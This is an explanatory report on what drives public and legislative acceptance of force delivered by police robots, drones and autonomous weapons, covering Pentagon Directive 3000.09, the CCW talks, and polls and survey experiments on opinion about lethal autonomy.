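# What drives public and legislative acceptance of machine-delivered force

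## Machine-delivered force and the bodies that rule on it

Machine-delivered force is physical force that a robot, drone or automated weapon applies to a person, whether or not a human controls the machine at that moment. Examples range from a police robot carrying an explosive charge to a munition that finds its own target after launch. The term includes less-lethal force, such as electric shock, pepper spray or rubber rounds, which is meant to incapacitate rather than kill.

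Publics and lawmakers have accepted military drones more readily than police robots. The United States has fired missiles from drones since 2001, and the practice has become ordinary enough to have its own command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026 to bring military drone operations together. In late 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's council, voted to let police kill with robots in rare emergencies, but it withdrew the permission a week later.

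The degree of autonomy cannot explain this contrast, because in San Francisco an officer would have steered the robot and set off the charge, much as a drone crew flies its aircraft and releases its missiles. The number of deaths cannot explain it either, since American drone strikes had killed thousands of people by then and the San Francisco rule dealt with a case that might never arise. Most of the explanation must lie in politics, specifically in who the likely target is, what people call the machine, and whether anyone has to hold a vote.

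### From remote control to full autonomy

Weapons differ in how much they leave to a human once someone has switched them on. Remote-controlled weapons leave the most, since an operator steers and fires them from a distance. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) applies the Pentagon's terms to real weapons and classes the American Switchblade 600 as mostly piloted. The Switchblade is a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area, then dives on its target and explodes. The bomb-disposal robots that many US police departments own are also remote-controlled.

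With a human in the loop, software may search for targets, track them and recommend one, but the machine cannot apply force until a person approves that use. Tan's example is the Altius, another American drone, whose operator makes the final decision.

The Pentagon has no category that matches this step exactly. The nearest is the "semi-autonomous weapon system", which the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, limits to targets that an operator has selected. The category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on the target after launch without further human approval. An operator may also select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model.

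Tan describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. The definition does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one at a time. If the drones' attacks then violate the laws of war, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is accountable.

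Further along the scale, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a human watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on US warships works this way. When its radar detects an incoming missile, the gun fires without waiting for approval, because the crew may have only seconds to respond. If the operator does nothing, the gun fires, whereas a weapon with a human in the loop would not.

The most autonomous weapons need no human supervision to attack. Israel's Harpy circles until it detects an enemy radar, then flies into it. Tan puts Russia's V2U drone in the same class and treats Turkey's Kargu-2 as disputed. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, but it is still disputed whether any of them chose a target without an operator.

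The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Phalanx and the Harpy both qualify, because a weapon can select its own targets even if a person is able to interrupt it. Some weapons have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so changing a setting can change a weapon's classification.

Police robots and most armed drones have had a human at the controls. Calling them "killer robots" is a choice of words that groups a bomb-disposal robot with autonomous weapons such as the Harpy, though the robot's operator could equally describe it as a long pole with a charge at the end. Both descriptions are partly accurate, since the robot is the means of killing and a person decides to kill.

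### Two standards of human control

Arguments over autonomous weapons are usually about how much human involvement is enough. Campaigners and many diplomats ask for meaningful human control, under which a human must understand, direct and answer for each use of force. The Pentagon instead asks that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a human to approve each shot.

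A commander might send a Harpy over a stretch of coast for two hours to strike any radar it detects. The commander has used judgment about the place, the time and the type of target, and that may well be enough under the Pentagon's standard. A campaigner would ask whether the commander could tell which radar the weapon would hit and who would be near it.

Tan points out that neither standard has an agreed definition. The US mission to the UN said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the weapon's setting. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Pentagon had carried the wording over from the 2012 version of the directive and missed a chance to clear up its ambiguities. A rule that fits a gun defending a ship would make little sense for a drone over a town, but a standard that changes with every setting gives outsiders very little to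 check. Government experts who met at the UN in September 2026 combined wording from both standards, writing that "control and human judgment" are needed.

### The bodies that decide

City councils control police budgets and, where state or local law allows, the terms on which police may use certain equipment. Their meetings are public, and their members live among the people against whom police might use a robot. State legislatures write statutes that bind every police department in the state, and can forbid weapons on police drones or allow some kinds.

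Congress pays for military weapons and sets defence policy each year through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). It has mostly asked to be kept informed. Section 1061 of the act for fiscal 2026 concerns notice of waivers under Directive 3000.09 and legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. A Senate committee went further in 2026 and approved its own rules for such weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the House version as less specific and more deferential to the Pentagon, and final passage as uncertain.

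The Pentagon sets its own rules for autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Under the 2023 version's review process, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. Before the armed forces field it, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must approve it again. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, will break off or ask an operator for instructions. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets change substantially.

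Four kinds of weapon skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attack, and that fire only at objects;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force (jamming is the obvious example) against objects.

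An autonomous weapon meant for use against people therefore always falls under the review, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives it for urgent military need. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, said in 2023 that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system, Breaking Defense reported. The Pentagon defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", rather than to zero, while still accomplishing the mission. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 2026 to update the directive.

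The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the UN treaty forum where states discuss autonomous weapons. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a deal. In November 2026 they agreed to two more years of talks but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In the UN General Assembly, all 193 member states vote and none has a veto. The Assembly's resolutions on weapons show where the majority stands, but they are not binding.

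| Machine | Who fires | Usual target | Who gives permission | Vote needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police robot | An officer, by remote control | An armed suspect | Police commanders | None in most places; a city council's in California and wherever else the law requires one |
| Police drone | An officer, by remote control | A suspect or a crowd | Police commanders, within state law and federal aviation rules | A state legislature's, where a statute forbids weapons on drones |
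| Military drone | A crew, by remote control | Enemy fighters, vehicles, buildings | The military chain of command | None for a single strike; Congress votes the money |
| Autonomous weapon | The weapon, after a person activates it | Missiles, radars, vehicles; people in some designs | Senior Pentagon officials, twice | None in the United States; consensus in the CCW for limits agreed there |

The last column favours adopting the machines. Ordinary law on the use of force applies to all of them, but in most places a police department or an army can adopt a new one without winning a vote, while opponents must win a vote to stop it. The CCW's consensus rule has a similar effect, since a single objecting state can block a treaty on autonomous weapons. San Francisco's police, by contrast, needed a vote first and had to ask for it in public.

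### Four ideas from political science

Political scientists have a few terms for how an issue reaches the agenda of such bodies and how people form opinions about it.

A focusing event is a sudden, visible incident that puts a problem on the political agenda. In July 2016, police in Dallas used a robot carrying an explosive to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. Few city councils had discussed armed robots before then, and within a day the subject was national news. Focusing events draw attention to a problem but do not settle what people conclude about it. Some people thought the Dallas tactic had spared a sixth officer, while others worried about the precedent it set.

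Framing means presenting an issue so that some considerations weigh more than others in people's judgment. A police chief and an opponent may agree on every fact about a robot, but the chief can describe it as a way to keep officers out of a gunman's line of fire and the opponent can describe it as a military weapon on a residential street.

An elite cue is a signal from a party leader or other trusted figure that people use to form an opinion. Hardly any voter has read Directive 3000.09, but people who hear that a president wants fewer limits on military AI can form a view in seconds, based on whether they admire or dislike that president. Cues ought to matter most on technical subjects like this one, where people have little else to go on.

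Salience is how much attention people pay to an issue and how much it affects their political behaviour. A person may tell a pollster that autonomous weapons are wrong but never write to a representative about them or consider them when voting. This opposition is sincere but puts almost no pressure on politicians, and twenty angry residents at a council meeting can have more influence.

### What counts as acceptance

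A society's acceptance of a weapon can mean that people approve of it in polls, that nobody protests against it, or that the law permits it.

Polls are the most direct measure of acceptance, but respondents may never have considered the question before being asked, and the wording can change the result. Absence of protest is harder to interpret because it may equally reflect contentment or ignorance. Ignorance is a real possibility for military systems, since the Pentagon has been largely unforthcoming about which weapons have gone through the directive's review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Machine-delivered force may be legal because a legislature voted to allow it or because no legislature ever took up the question.

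Legality, legislative approval and public acceptance do not always go together. Dallas police used their robot without a council vote on the tactic. San Francisco police won a recorded vote, but protest reversed it within days. Autonomous weapons are lawful in the United States, subject to review, and seldom cause street protests, although many people tell pollsters that they oppose them. Even legal status can be uncertain. Tan reads the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon for deployment, but the Pentagon has not directly said so.

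## What polls find about machines that use lethal force

Most polls on autonomous weapons describe a weapon that picks its own targets, then ask people whether they support or oppose it. Between 2013 and 2021, these polls usually found majorities of 55% to 61% opposed. In early 2026, researchers asked people in nine countries to rate six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale. The average answer leaned towards approval in almost every case, even for a system that attacks without human intervention. Opinion may have softened since the earlier polls, but the different questions could explain most of the contrast.

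### Support-or-oppose polls, 2013 to 2021

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed 1,000 Americans through YouGov in 2013 and reported the results on the blog Duck of Minerva. Respondents read that several nations were developing robotic weapons that could "independently make targeting and firing decisions without a human in the loop", according to the wording reprinted by Jason Millar and AJung Moon. Asked how they felt about the trend towards using such weapons in war, 55% were opposed, most of them strongly, while 26% were in favour and 18% were not sure.

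Carpenter also tested whether labels mattered. Her question about people's view of the weapons randomly used either "robotic weapons" or "lethal robots". A later question asked about support for a ban and mentioned either a campaign against "fully autonomous weapons" or the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which was then a new coalition seeking a treaty. *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, by Millar and Moon, reports that the ban campaign had 53% support and that the labels made no difference. This is only modest evidence that the phrase "killer robots" doesn't affect opinion, since people read it as part of an organisation's name and after they had given their view of the weapons.

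The most common reason supporters gave was protecting American troops. Military personnel, veterans and their families were nevertheless more opposed than the general public. Active-duty troops were the most opposed, although a sample of 1,000 can include very few of them.

The Open Roboethics initiative's *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) covers 54 countries but has a much weaker sample. A Canadian research council funded the work, volunteers translated and shared the survey, and anyone could take it online. The 1,002 respondents had an average age of 34, and more than a third lived in the United States or Canada. This sample falls well short of supporting Robohub's headline, *Global majority want autonomous weapons banned* (2015).

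The 67% who wanted all types banned were asked which types to ban if there were a ban, and 14% chose none. When asked directly, 56% opposed developing or using autonomous weapons. The initiative's figure of 85% against offensive use combines that 56% with 29% who would allow the weapons only for defence, or would develop them but never use them.

The survey's most useful questions compared autonomous weapons with remote-controlled ones. If their country went to war, 71% of respondents would not support using autonomous weapons over remote-controlled ones, and 60% would rather be attacked by remote-controlled ones. A general dislike of weapons cannot explain these answers, because both options are lethal.

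The longest series of polls comes from the market research company Ipsos. *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons* reports a 2017 round and names no outside sponsor. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the next two rounds. In these, respondents read that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of lethal autonomous weapons, which could choose and attack targets with no human involved, and that current drones are different because humans select and attack the targets. They then said how they felt about using autonomous weapons in war.

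| Poll | Who was behind it | Sample | Opposed | In favour | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2013 | Academic researcher | 1,000 Americans | 55% | 26% | 18% |
| Ipsos, January 2017 | No outside sponsor named | 11,500 adults in about two dozen countries | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| Ipsos, December 2018 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | 500 to 1,000 people in each of 26 countries | 61% | 22% | 17% |
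| Ipsos, November 2020 to January 2021 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | 20,505 adults in 28 countries | 61% | 21% | 17% |

Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, took the rise from 56% to 61% as a sign that public sentiment was hardening. The 2018 round added Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands, where opposition was 73%, 41% and 68%. Those figures average about 61%, so adding these countries did not raise the total.

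The wording is a more likely explanation. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) presents the question as the same in all three rounds, but Human Rights Watch notes that it was slightly revised in 2018. The 2017 version, which appears in Mines Action Canada's *New poll indicates that 55% of Canadians oppose autonomous weapons systems*, used the term "autonomous weapons systems" without the word "lethal".

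Part of the rise also came from implausibly large swings in China and Turkey, where opposition went up by 24 and 21 points in under two years. Those two countries account for about two points of the five-point rise. In both, Ipsos's respondents were more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. By the next round, opposition in China had dropped from 60% to 53%, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

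The Ipsos polls on autonomous weapons are better evidence that majority opposition is stable than that it is growing. In the 2020–21 round, opposition was 55% in the United States, 56% in the United Kingdom and 58% in Russia, all of which were developing these weapons. India was the only country where supporters outnumbered opponents, with 56% in favour. Ipsos ran another poll for Lex International in autumn 2024, but *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024) gives the method without the results.

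Ipsos also asked opponents for their reasons and let them choose several. In the 2020–21 round, 66% said that machines should not be allowed to kill, 53% that the weapons would be unaccountable, 42% that they might fail technically and 24% that they would be illegal. The most common reason is a form of principled opposition, which means rejecting a weapon whatever its results. Worry about technical failure is conditional opposition, which could fade if the weapon proved reliable. Because many people chose more than one reason, the poll cannot show how many of the 66% would still object if the weapon worked well. Measuring that requires experiments that randomly vary the argument people read.

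### Six military uses of AI in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the most detailed recent data. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 internet users aged 18 or over in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation funded the study, and the researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data. Fieldwork ran from 28 January to 2 March 2026, around the time of the Pentagon's public dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of its models.

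Respondents rated how appropriate they found six uses of AI, from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three involve lethal force and three do not. Each set has one use in which the AI supports a decision, one in which it works with a human in the loop and one in which it acts autonomously. The last column below is the simple average of the nine national averages.

| Use of AI | Lethal | Role of the AI | UK | US | China | Nine countries |
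|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | No | Decision support | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.50 | 5.27 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | No | Human in the loop | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.47 | 5.15 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | Autonomous | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.52 | 5.10 |
| Identifying possible targets for future air strikes | Yes | Decision support | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.41 | 5.05 |
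| Suggesting attack options during combat | Yes | Human in the loop | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.40 | 4.92 |
| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | Yes | Autonomous | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.98 | 4.51 |

Fully autonomous lethal force had the lowest rating in every country. Removing the human lowered the nine-country average by about four tenths of a point for lethal uses, but by less than a tenth for non-lethal ones. People seem to object to the combination of killing and autonomy much more than to autonomy itself. Similarly, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) found across 251 studies that people tend to welcome AI that adds to human ability and grow sceptical when it seems to replace human judgement.

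Jungherr and colleagues conclude that publics are conditionally permissive, partly because average support in every country was above the scale's midpoint. They give that midpoint as 3.5, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. Their conclusion still holds, though by a smaller margin, because 53 of the 54 averages (six uses in nine countries) are above 4. The exception is the British rating of 3.89 for autonomous lethal force.

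Some other ratings for that use are close to 4, including Germany's 4.15, Finland's 4.22 and America's 4.31. With around 750 answers per country, the margin of error is about 0.14, so the British average is statistically indistinguishable from 4 and the German average is only just outside that margin.

Americans rated autonomous lethal force 4.31 on average, near the midpoint of the seven-point scale. That average probably reflects many people who strongly approve and many who strongly object, rather than widespread mild approval. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread, was 1.97, and it would have been 2 if equal numbers of people had chosen each of the seven points.

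### Who supports military AI

Jungherr and colleagues then averaged each person's six ratings into an index of support and used a regression to relate it to that person's views on AI's benefits and risks, on military force, and on whether machines may ever decide to kill. Each coefficient is the difference in support associated with a one-point difference in one attitude, among people in the same country who are alike on everything else in the model.

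Suppose two Germans of the same age, sex and education give the same answers, except that one rates the benefits of AI at 3 and the other at 5. The coefficient for perceived benefits is 0.45, so the model predicts that the second person's support will be 0.90 points higher. If they instead differed by two points on hawkishness (acceptance of military force), the gap would be 0.34 points, because that coefficient is 0.17. A two-point difference in principled opposition would change support by only 0.02 points, and its coefficient (−0.01) is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

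Principled opposition matters more when the researchers look at autonomous lethal force alone. Its coefficient becomes −0.13, so a two-point difference lowers support by 0.26 points. Hawkishness weakens to 0.09 and perceived benefits strengthen to 0.53, so two-point differences in these raise support by 0.18 and 1.06 points. Offsetting that 1.06 would take a difference of about eight points in principled opposition, but the scale spans only six. Even for the weapon that campaigners want to ban, then, general optimism about AI predicts people's answers much better than moral objection to machines that kill.

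These associations were measured at a single moment, and they do not show that making people more optimistic about AI would make them accept autonomous weapons. People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive of military AI (0.10). The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that some respondents fear rivals will have the technology, or that people who think AI is powerful expect both good and harm from it.

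Response habits may also contribute to the link. Every statement about benefits and risks invited agreement, and some people choose high numbers whatever the statement, so they would score high on benefits, risks and support alike. Ipsos removed 1,388 respondents for rushing or for giving identical answers down a list, but that would catch only the most obvious cases. Choosing high numbers by habit could inflate the 0.45 a little, though it is unlikely to produce a link that large on its own.

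Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive, as were Americans and Britons who trusted the United States. A two-point difference in trust went with a difference of only about a tenth of a point in support.

### Why the two kinds of poll disagree

Support-or-oppose polls report the share of people on each side, while graded batteries are usually reported as averages, so a majority can disapprove even when the average is favorable. If six of ten people rate a weapon at 3 and four rate it at 7, the average is 4.6, which is above the midpoint, yet six of the ten disapprove. The published averages therefore do not rule out a majority against autonomous lethal force in some countries. The index of all six uses looks even more permissive because five of them are less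 controversial.

The questions also described different weapons. In the campaign's polls, Ipsos asked about autonomous weapons in war without specifying a mission. The 2026 respondents rated an AI-controlled "defence system" that destroys "enemy units on the battlefield". Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that this item is defensive and expect that principled opposition would have mattered more for an offensive weapon.

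Millar and Moon explain that when a poll question names a mission, people can end up judging the mission instead of the technology. They imagine a poll asking whether the government should use "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. People could answer without knowing what a phased cyclotron is, because they want protection from terrorists. The same criticism applies to polls on drone strikes that mention terrorist suspects. Millar and Moon prefer questions about the technology itself, but the political scientist Michael Horowitz has pointed out that without a mission to consider, people may picture the Terminator. No wording avoids both problems, but a question that names a mission is often closer to the choice a legislature faces.

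The 2026 survey contains direct evidence of how much wording matters, because the same people also gave their views on lethal autonomy in general. Americans' agreement that life-and-death decisions must never be left to machines without human control averaged 6.05 out of 7, and no country averaged below 5.49. Chinese respondents gave the same average, 4.98, to the statement that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable and to the appropriateness of the system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, so both opponents and supporters of these weapons could cite the survey accurately.

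Public opinion may also have really changed. Jungherr and colleagues note that autonomous drones had become an important feature of the war in Ukraine by 2026, and familiarity could have made such weapons seem less alien. The Ipsos rounds and the 2026 survey share no questions, so comparing them can't measure any change in opinion.

### Sponsors, undecided people and low knowledge

The campaign's sponsorship probably had a limited effect on the answers. Carpenter's academic survey and the 2017 Ipsos round, which names no sponsor, found 55% and 56% opposed, within five or six points of the campaign's polls. The effect of sponsorship is clearer in what a poll asks and how its owner reports it. Human Rights Watch (2021), which helped to found the campaign, reported 62% opposed where Ipsos reported 61%, and stressed that 75% of those with a firm opinion were opposed.

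The campaign also commissioned a YouGov poll in ten European countries in October 2019, in which 73% said their country should work towards an international ban, according to Human Rights Watch (2019). Agreeing is easy, since the respondent gives up nothing and the question mentions no military drawback. In Carpenter's survey, though, slightly fewer Americans backed the ban campaign than opposed the weapons, and many of those against the campaign said that only the military should make such decisions.

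The 75% figure excludes respondents who were unsure, which amounts to assuming they would split like everyone else. In the 2020–21 round, they made up 30% of respondents in France, 29% in Japan and 26% in the Netherlands. When Carpenter asked undecided Americans to explain their answers, many had serious reservations and leaned towards caution. One said the weapons sounded like "something I would oppose".

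Undecided people also affect the 2026 figures, but there the public looks more permissive because the national averages exclude them. Of the 9,000 respondents, 1,097 rated none of the six uses, mostly because they chose "cannot assess". The share who did so ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. These respondents were more often older, female and less educated, saw fewer benefits in AI and had stronger principled objections to lethal autonomy.

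Jungherr and colleagues estimated the missing answers from people's other responses, and the overall average for the six uses changed only from 4.99 to 4.97. That is reassuring if people who decline to answer think like similar people who do answer, but no one can check whether they do.

Many respondents probably first learn what an autonomous weapon is from the sentence before the question, so their answers depend heavily on that sentence. But people who know little about these weapons can still have solid reasons for their views. In an earlier study that Millar and Moon describe, people who supported armed, remote-controlled Predator drones gave practical reasons, such as the safety of soldiers. Many of them rejected autonomous Predators because they believed humans should always make life-and-death decisions. The study asked about the remote-controlled drones first and described them as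 keeping pilots out of danger, which may have sharpened the contrast.

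## How the case made for a weapon changes support for it

Polls that ask people why they oppose autonomous weapons don't show how many would change their minds if the weapons worked well. Survey experiments give better evidence because researchers can change one fact about the weapon and compare responses. In these experiments, most of them American, opinion changed a lot when people read that the weapon would make fewer mistakes, but hardly at all when they read that an officer would be held responsible for it.

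### How a survey experiment works

A survey experiment can test whether describing an autonomous weapon as accurate increases support for it. A poll showing that people who think such weapons are accurate also tend to support them is not enough, because people who like new technology may be more inclined both to believe the weapons are accurate and to support them. In the experiment, half the respondents, chosen at random, read that the weapon is accurate. The other half read the same text without that sentence, and everyone answers the same question. With a couple of hundred people in each half, the groups will be much alike in age, party and enthusiasm for technology, so a difference in support too large to be chance must come from the sentence.

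The gap in support between groups has a margin of error. If each group has 200 people and about one in ten supports the weapon, a difference of less than six points could easily be due to chance. Respondents also have to accept the stated fact without hearing a rebuttal, whereas in a real debate a general would claim that the weapon is accurate and a campaigner would dispute it.

### Protecting troops and working better

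Michael Horowitz published the best-known early experiment in *Research & Politics* in 2016. He put a version of Charli Carpenter's 2013 question to a convenience sample of Americans (people who were easy to recruit). Some also read that the weapons would protect American troops, some that they were more effective than other weapons, and others that they were not.

Among respondents who read no context, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure, according to Carpenter's Duck of Minerva blog post *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). Horowitz reported significantly more support among respondents who read the favourable descriptions. *Autonomous Weapons in the News* (2016), from CNAS, the Washington think tank where Horowitz was also a fellow, identifies troop protection and relative effectiveness as the context that mattered.

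Carpenter pointed out that 50% of respondents stayed opposed even after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective. Since 48% were opposed without that description, the favourable description would have won over no opponents. Support could still have risen if most of the people who changed their answers came from the 15% of the sample who were undecided.

### Accident risk, responsibility and dignity

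In Horowitz's design, someone who dislikes all weapons counts as an opponent of autonomous ones. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka avoided that problem in *Algorithmic Aversion?* by making people choose between two lethal drones. Their 999 American respondents, recruited online in June 2022, read about a UN-mandated mission against the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. Intelligence pointed to a training camp in a village, and the commander could send a drone whose pilot picks the target or one whose computer program does. Both drones would keep the mission's troops out of danger, and both might mistake civilians for insurgents.

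The survey then randomly assigned each respondent to one of five versions. The control group read nothing more. Three groups read about the two drones' record in past operations. One read that the drones had been equally likely to misidentify civilians, another that the remote-controlled drone had been somewhat more likely to, and the third that it had been much more likely to. The fifth group read that the risks were equal and that officers in the chain of command would be held responsible for unlawful deaths.

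Only 7% of the control group chose the autonomous drone, which is odds of 7 to 93, or 0.075. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka report the changes from there as odds ratios, converted here to percentages. The odds ratio for "equal risk" against the control group was 2.01, which doubles the odds to about 0.15 and raises the share to about 13%. Telling people that the human-piloted drone was somewhat riskier multiplied those odds by 10.24, to about 1.55, or a 61% share.

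| What respondents read about civilians | Odds ratio against the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about error rates | – | 7% |
| Both drones equally risky | 2.01 | about 13% |
| Remote-controlled drone somewhat riskier | 10.24 | about 61% |
| Remote-controlled drone much riskier | 1.24 (could be chance) | about 66% |

When nothing else separated the drones, about 87% of the group wanted the one with a human pilot (second row). But a majority chose the autonomous drone when it posed a modestly lower risk to civilians (third row), and a much larger difference in risk hardly raised that share.

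Part of people's initial aversion to autonomous weapons comes from assuming that they make more mistakes. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, respondents who read the control version guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55% of the time and the remote-controlled one about 37%. Many people in the control group gave this reason themselves, writing that a program could not tell civilians from insurgents. But people who thought the risks were equal still preferred the pilot, so the assumption does not explain all of the aversion.

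The promise that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no significant difference. With about 200 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect of about five points, but not one as large as the accuracy effect. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it harder to hold anyone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone, and 55% thought moral responsibility harder to assign. Neither belief predicted which drone they chose. The beliefs that predicted their choice were that the autonomous drone would make fewer targeting mistakes, that it would be more likely to complete the mission, and that killing by a computer program would be more ethical.

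The campaigners' most principled argument is that autonomous weapons violate human dignity, since better sensors could not answer that objection. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka could not randomly assign people a concern for dignity, so they measured it a month later among 836 of the same respondents. They averaged answers on whether even terrorists deserve dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an autonomous execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity more than existing methods. Respondents with higher scores were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone over the piloted one. This correlation is partly built into the measure, because agreeing that only humans should kill humans nearly amounts to preferring the piloted drone. It was also weaker among respondents who had read that the piloted drone was riskier for civilians.

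Few people seem to think in terms of dignity. In the survey of 1,037, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the drones, though 41% thought that death by computer program was less ethical. One respondent in the main experiment wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands", which is a principled moral objection but not one about the victim's dignity.

### The same test in four countries

This research relies on American samples and terrorist targets, which is a weakness because people may approve of almost any weapon aimed at terrorists. The three Prague researchers and Anja Dahlmann repeated the test in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China (Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, *Mind over Metal*). They varied the information respondents read about targeting risk and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

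Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* found that risk information changed support in a similar way in all four countries, while the identity of the enemy had no significant effect. The terrorist scenario therefore probably did not inflate the earlier American results by much, and sensitivity to civilian risk is not unique to Americans. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall, as they were in the nine-country survey.

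### Which opponents could change their minds

Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, offer a theory of who can be persuaded. They argue that the stability of an attitude depends on whether moral conviction lies behind it and whether the person cares about what the weapon is or what it does. An earlier draft, *Morally Opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2020), names the four resulting types: operational outcome, moral outcome, moral instinct and technology sceptics.

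People who reason from operational outcomes want to know whether the weapon works, so good results should win them over. Those who reason from moral instinct object to a machine deciding to kill, whatever the results, so evidence should hardly change their view. Technology sceptics distrust the machine without much moral feeling, and familiarity might reduce that distrust. People of the moral-outcome type have strong moral convictions about who dies, so they would move towards support if autonomous weapons turned out to spare civilians. Polls that offer "it is morally wrong" as a reason for opposition therefore group people whose moral objection depends on outcomes with people who object on principle.

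Two surveys in the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large American election survey, supported the scheme. Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had varied reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially whether civilians were protected.

The Prague experiment allows a rough estimate of how many opponents of autonomous drones would change their minds. In the control group, 93% chose the remote-controlled drone. Among people who read that this drone was riskier for civilians, between 34% and 39% still chose it. This suggests that about two in five of those who initially prefer the pilot would keep that choice despite the greater risk to civilians, and the rest would switch. The estimate could be too high or too low. Some who stayed with the pilot may have doubted the numbers or not taken them in, and some who switched may still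 believe that machines should never kill but think additional civilian deaths are worse.

Two in five is well below the 66% of opponents who told Ipsos that machines should not be allowed to kill. The samples and questions differ, but a gap that wide suggests many people who state a principle treat it as one consideration among several. The nine-country survey also suggests this, since principled objection was a much weaker predictor there than general optimism about AI.

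An argument can also make people see an issue in more moral terms. In three experiments with American adults, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues tested messages against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Moral messages persuaded people and also moralized their attitudes, which the researchers warn may leave them less willing to compromise. If the same holds for weapons, people persuaded by a moral campaign against a weapon would be harder to win back later. Nobody has shown that it does, and the effect may be smaller for weapons because people already see killing as a moral issue.

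### When rivals have the weapon

Support for AI weapons also rose in two surveys when respondents were asked to suppose that other countries were developing them. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it, but 53% supported it if other nations developed them first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) puts the sample at 3,128 adults, interviewed in April and May, and reports that strong support rose by 13 points to 25%. *Adopting AI* (2023) cites a 2018 survey by West in which support for AI in warfare rose from 30% to 45% if adversaries were developing similar weapons.

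These rises of 14 and 15 points come from comparing two questions in the same poll. A person who has just said no and is then asked "but what if others build them first?" may feel prompted to reconsider, so asking the second question may itself cause part of the rise. Random assignment removes that problem. *AI on the Battlefield?* (2025) reports a survey experiment with 2,500 Americans in which information that other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons raised support.

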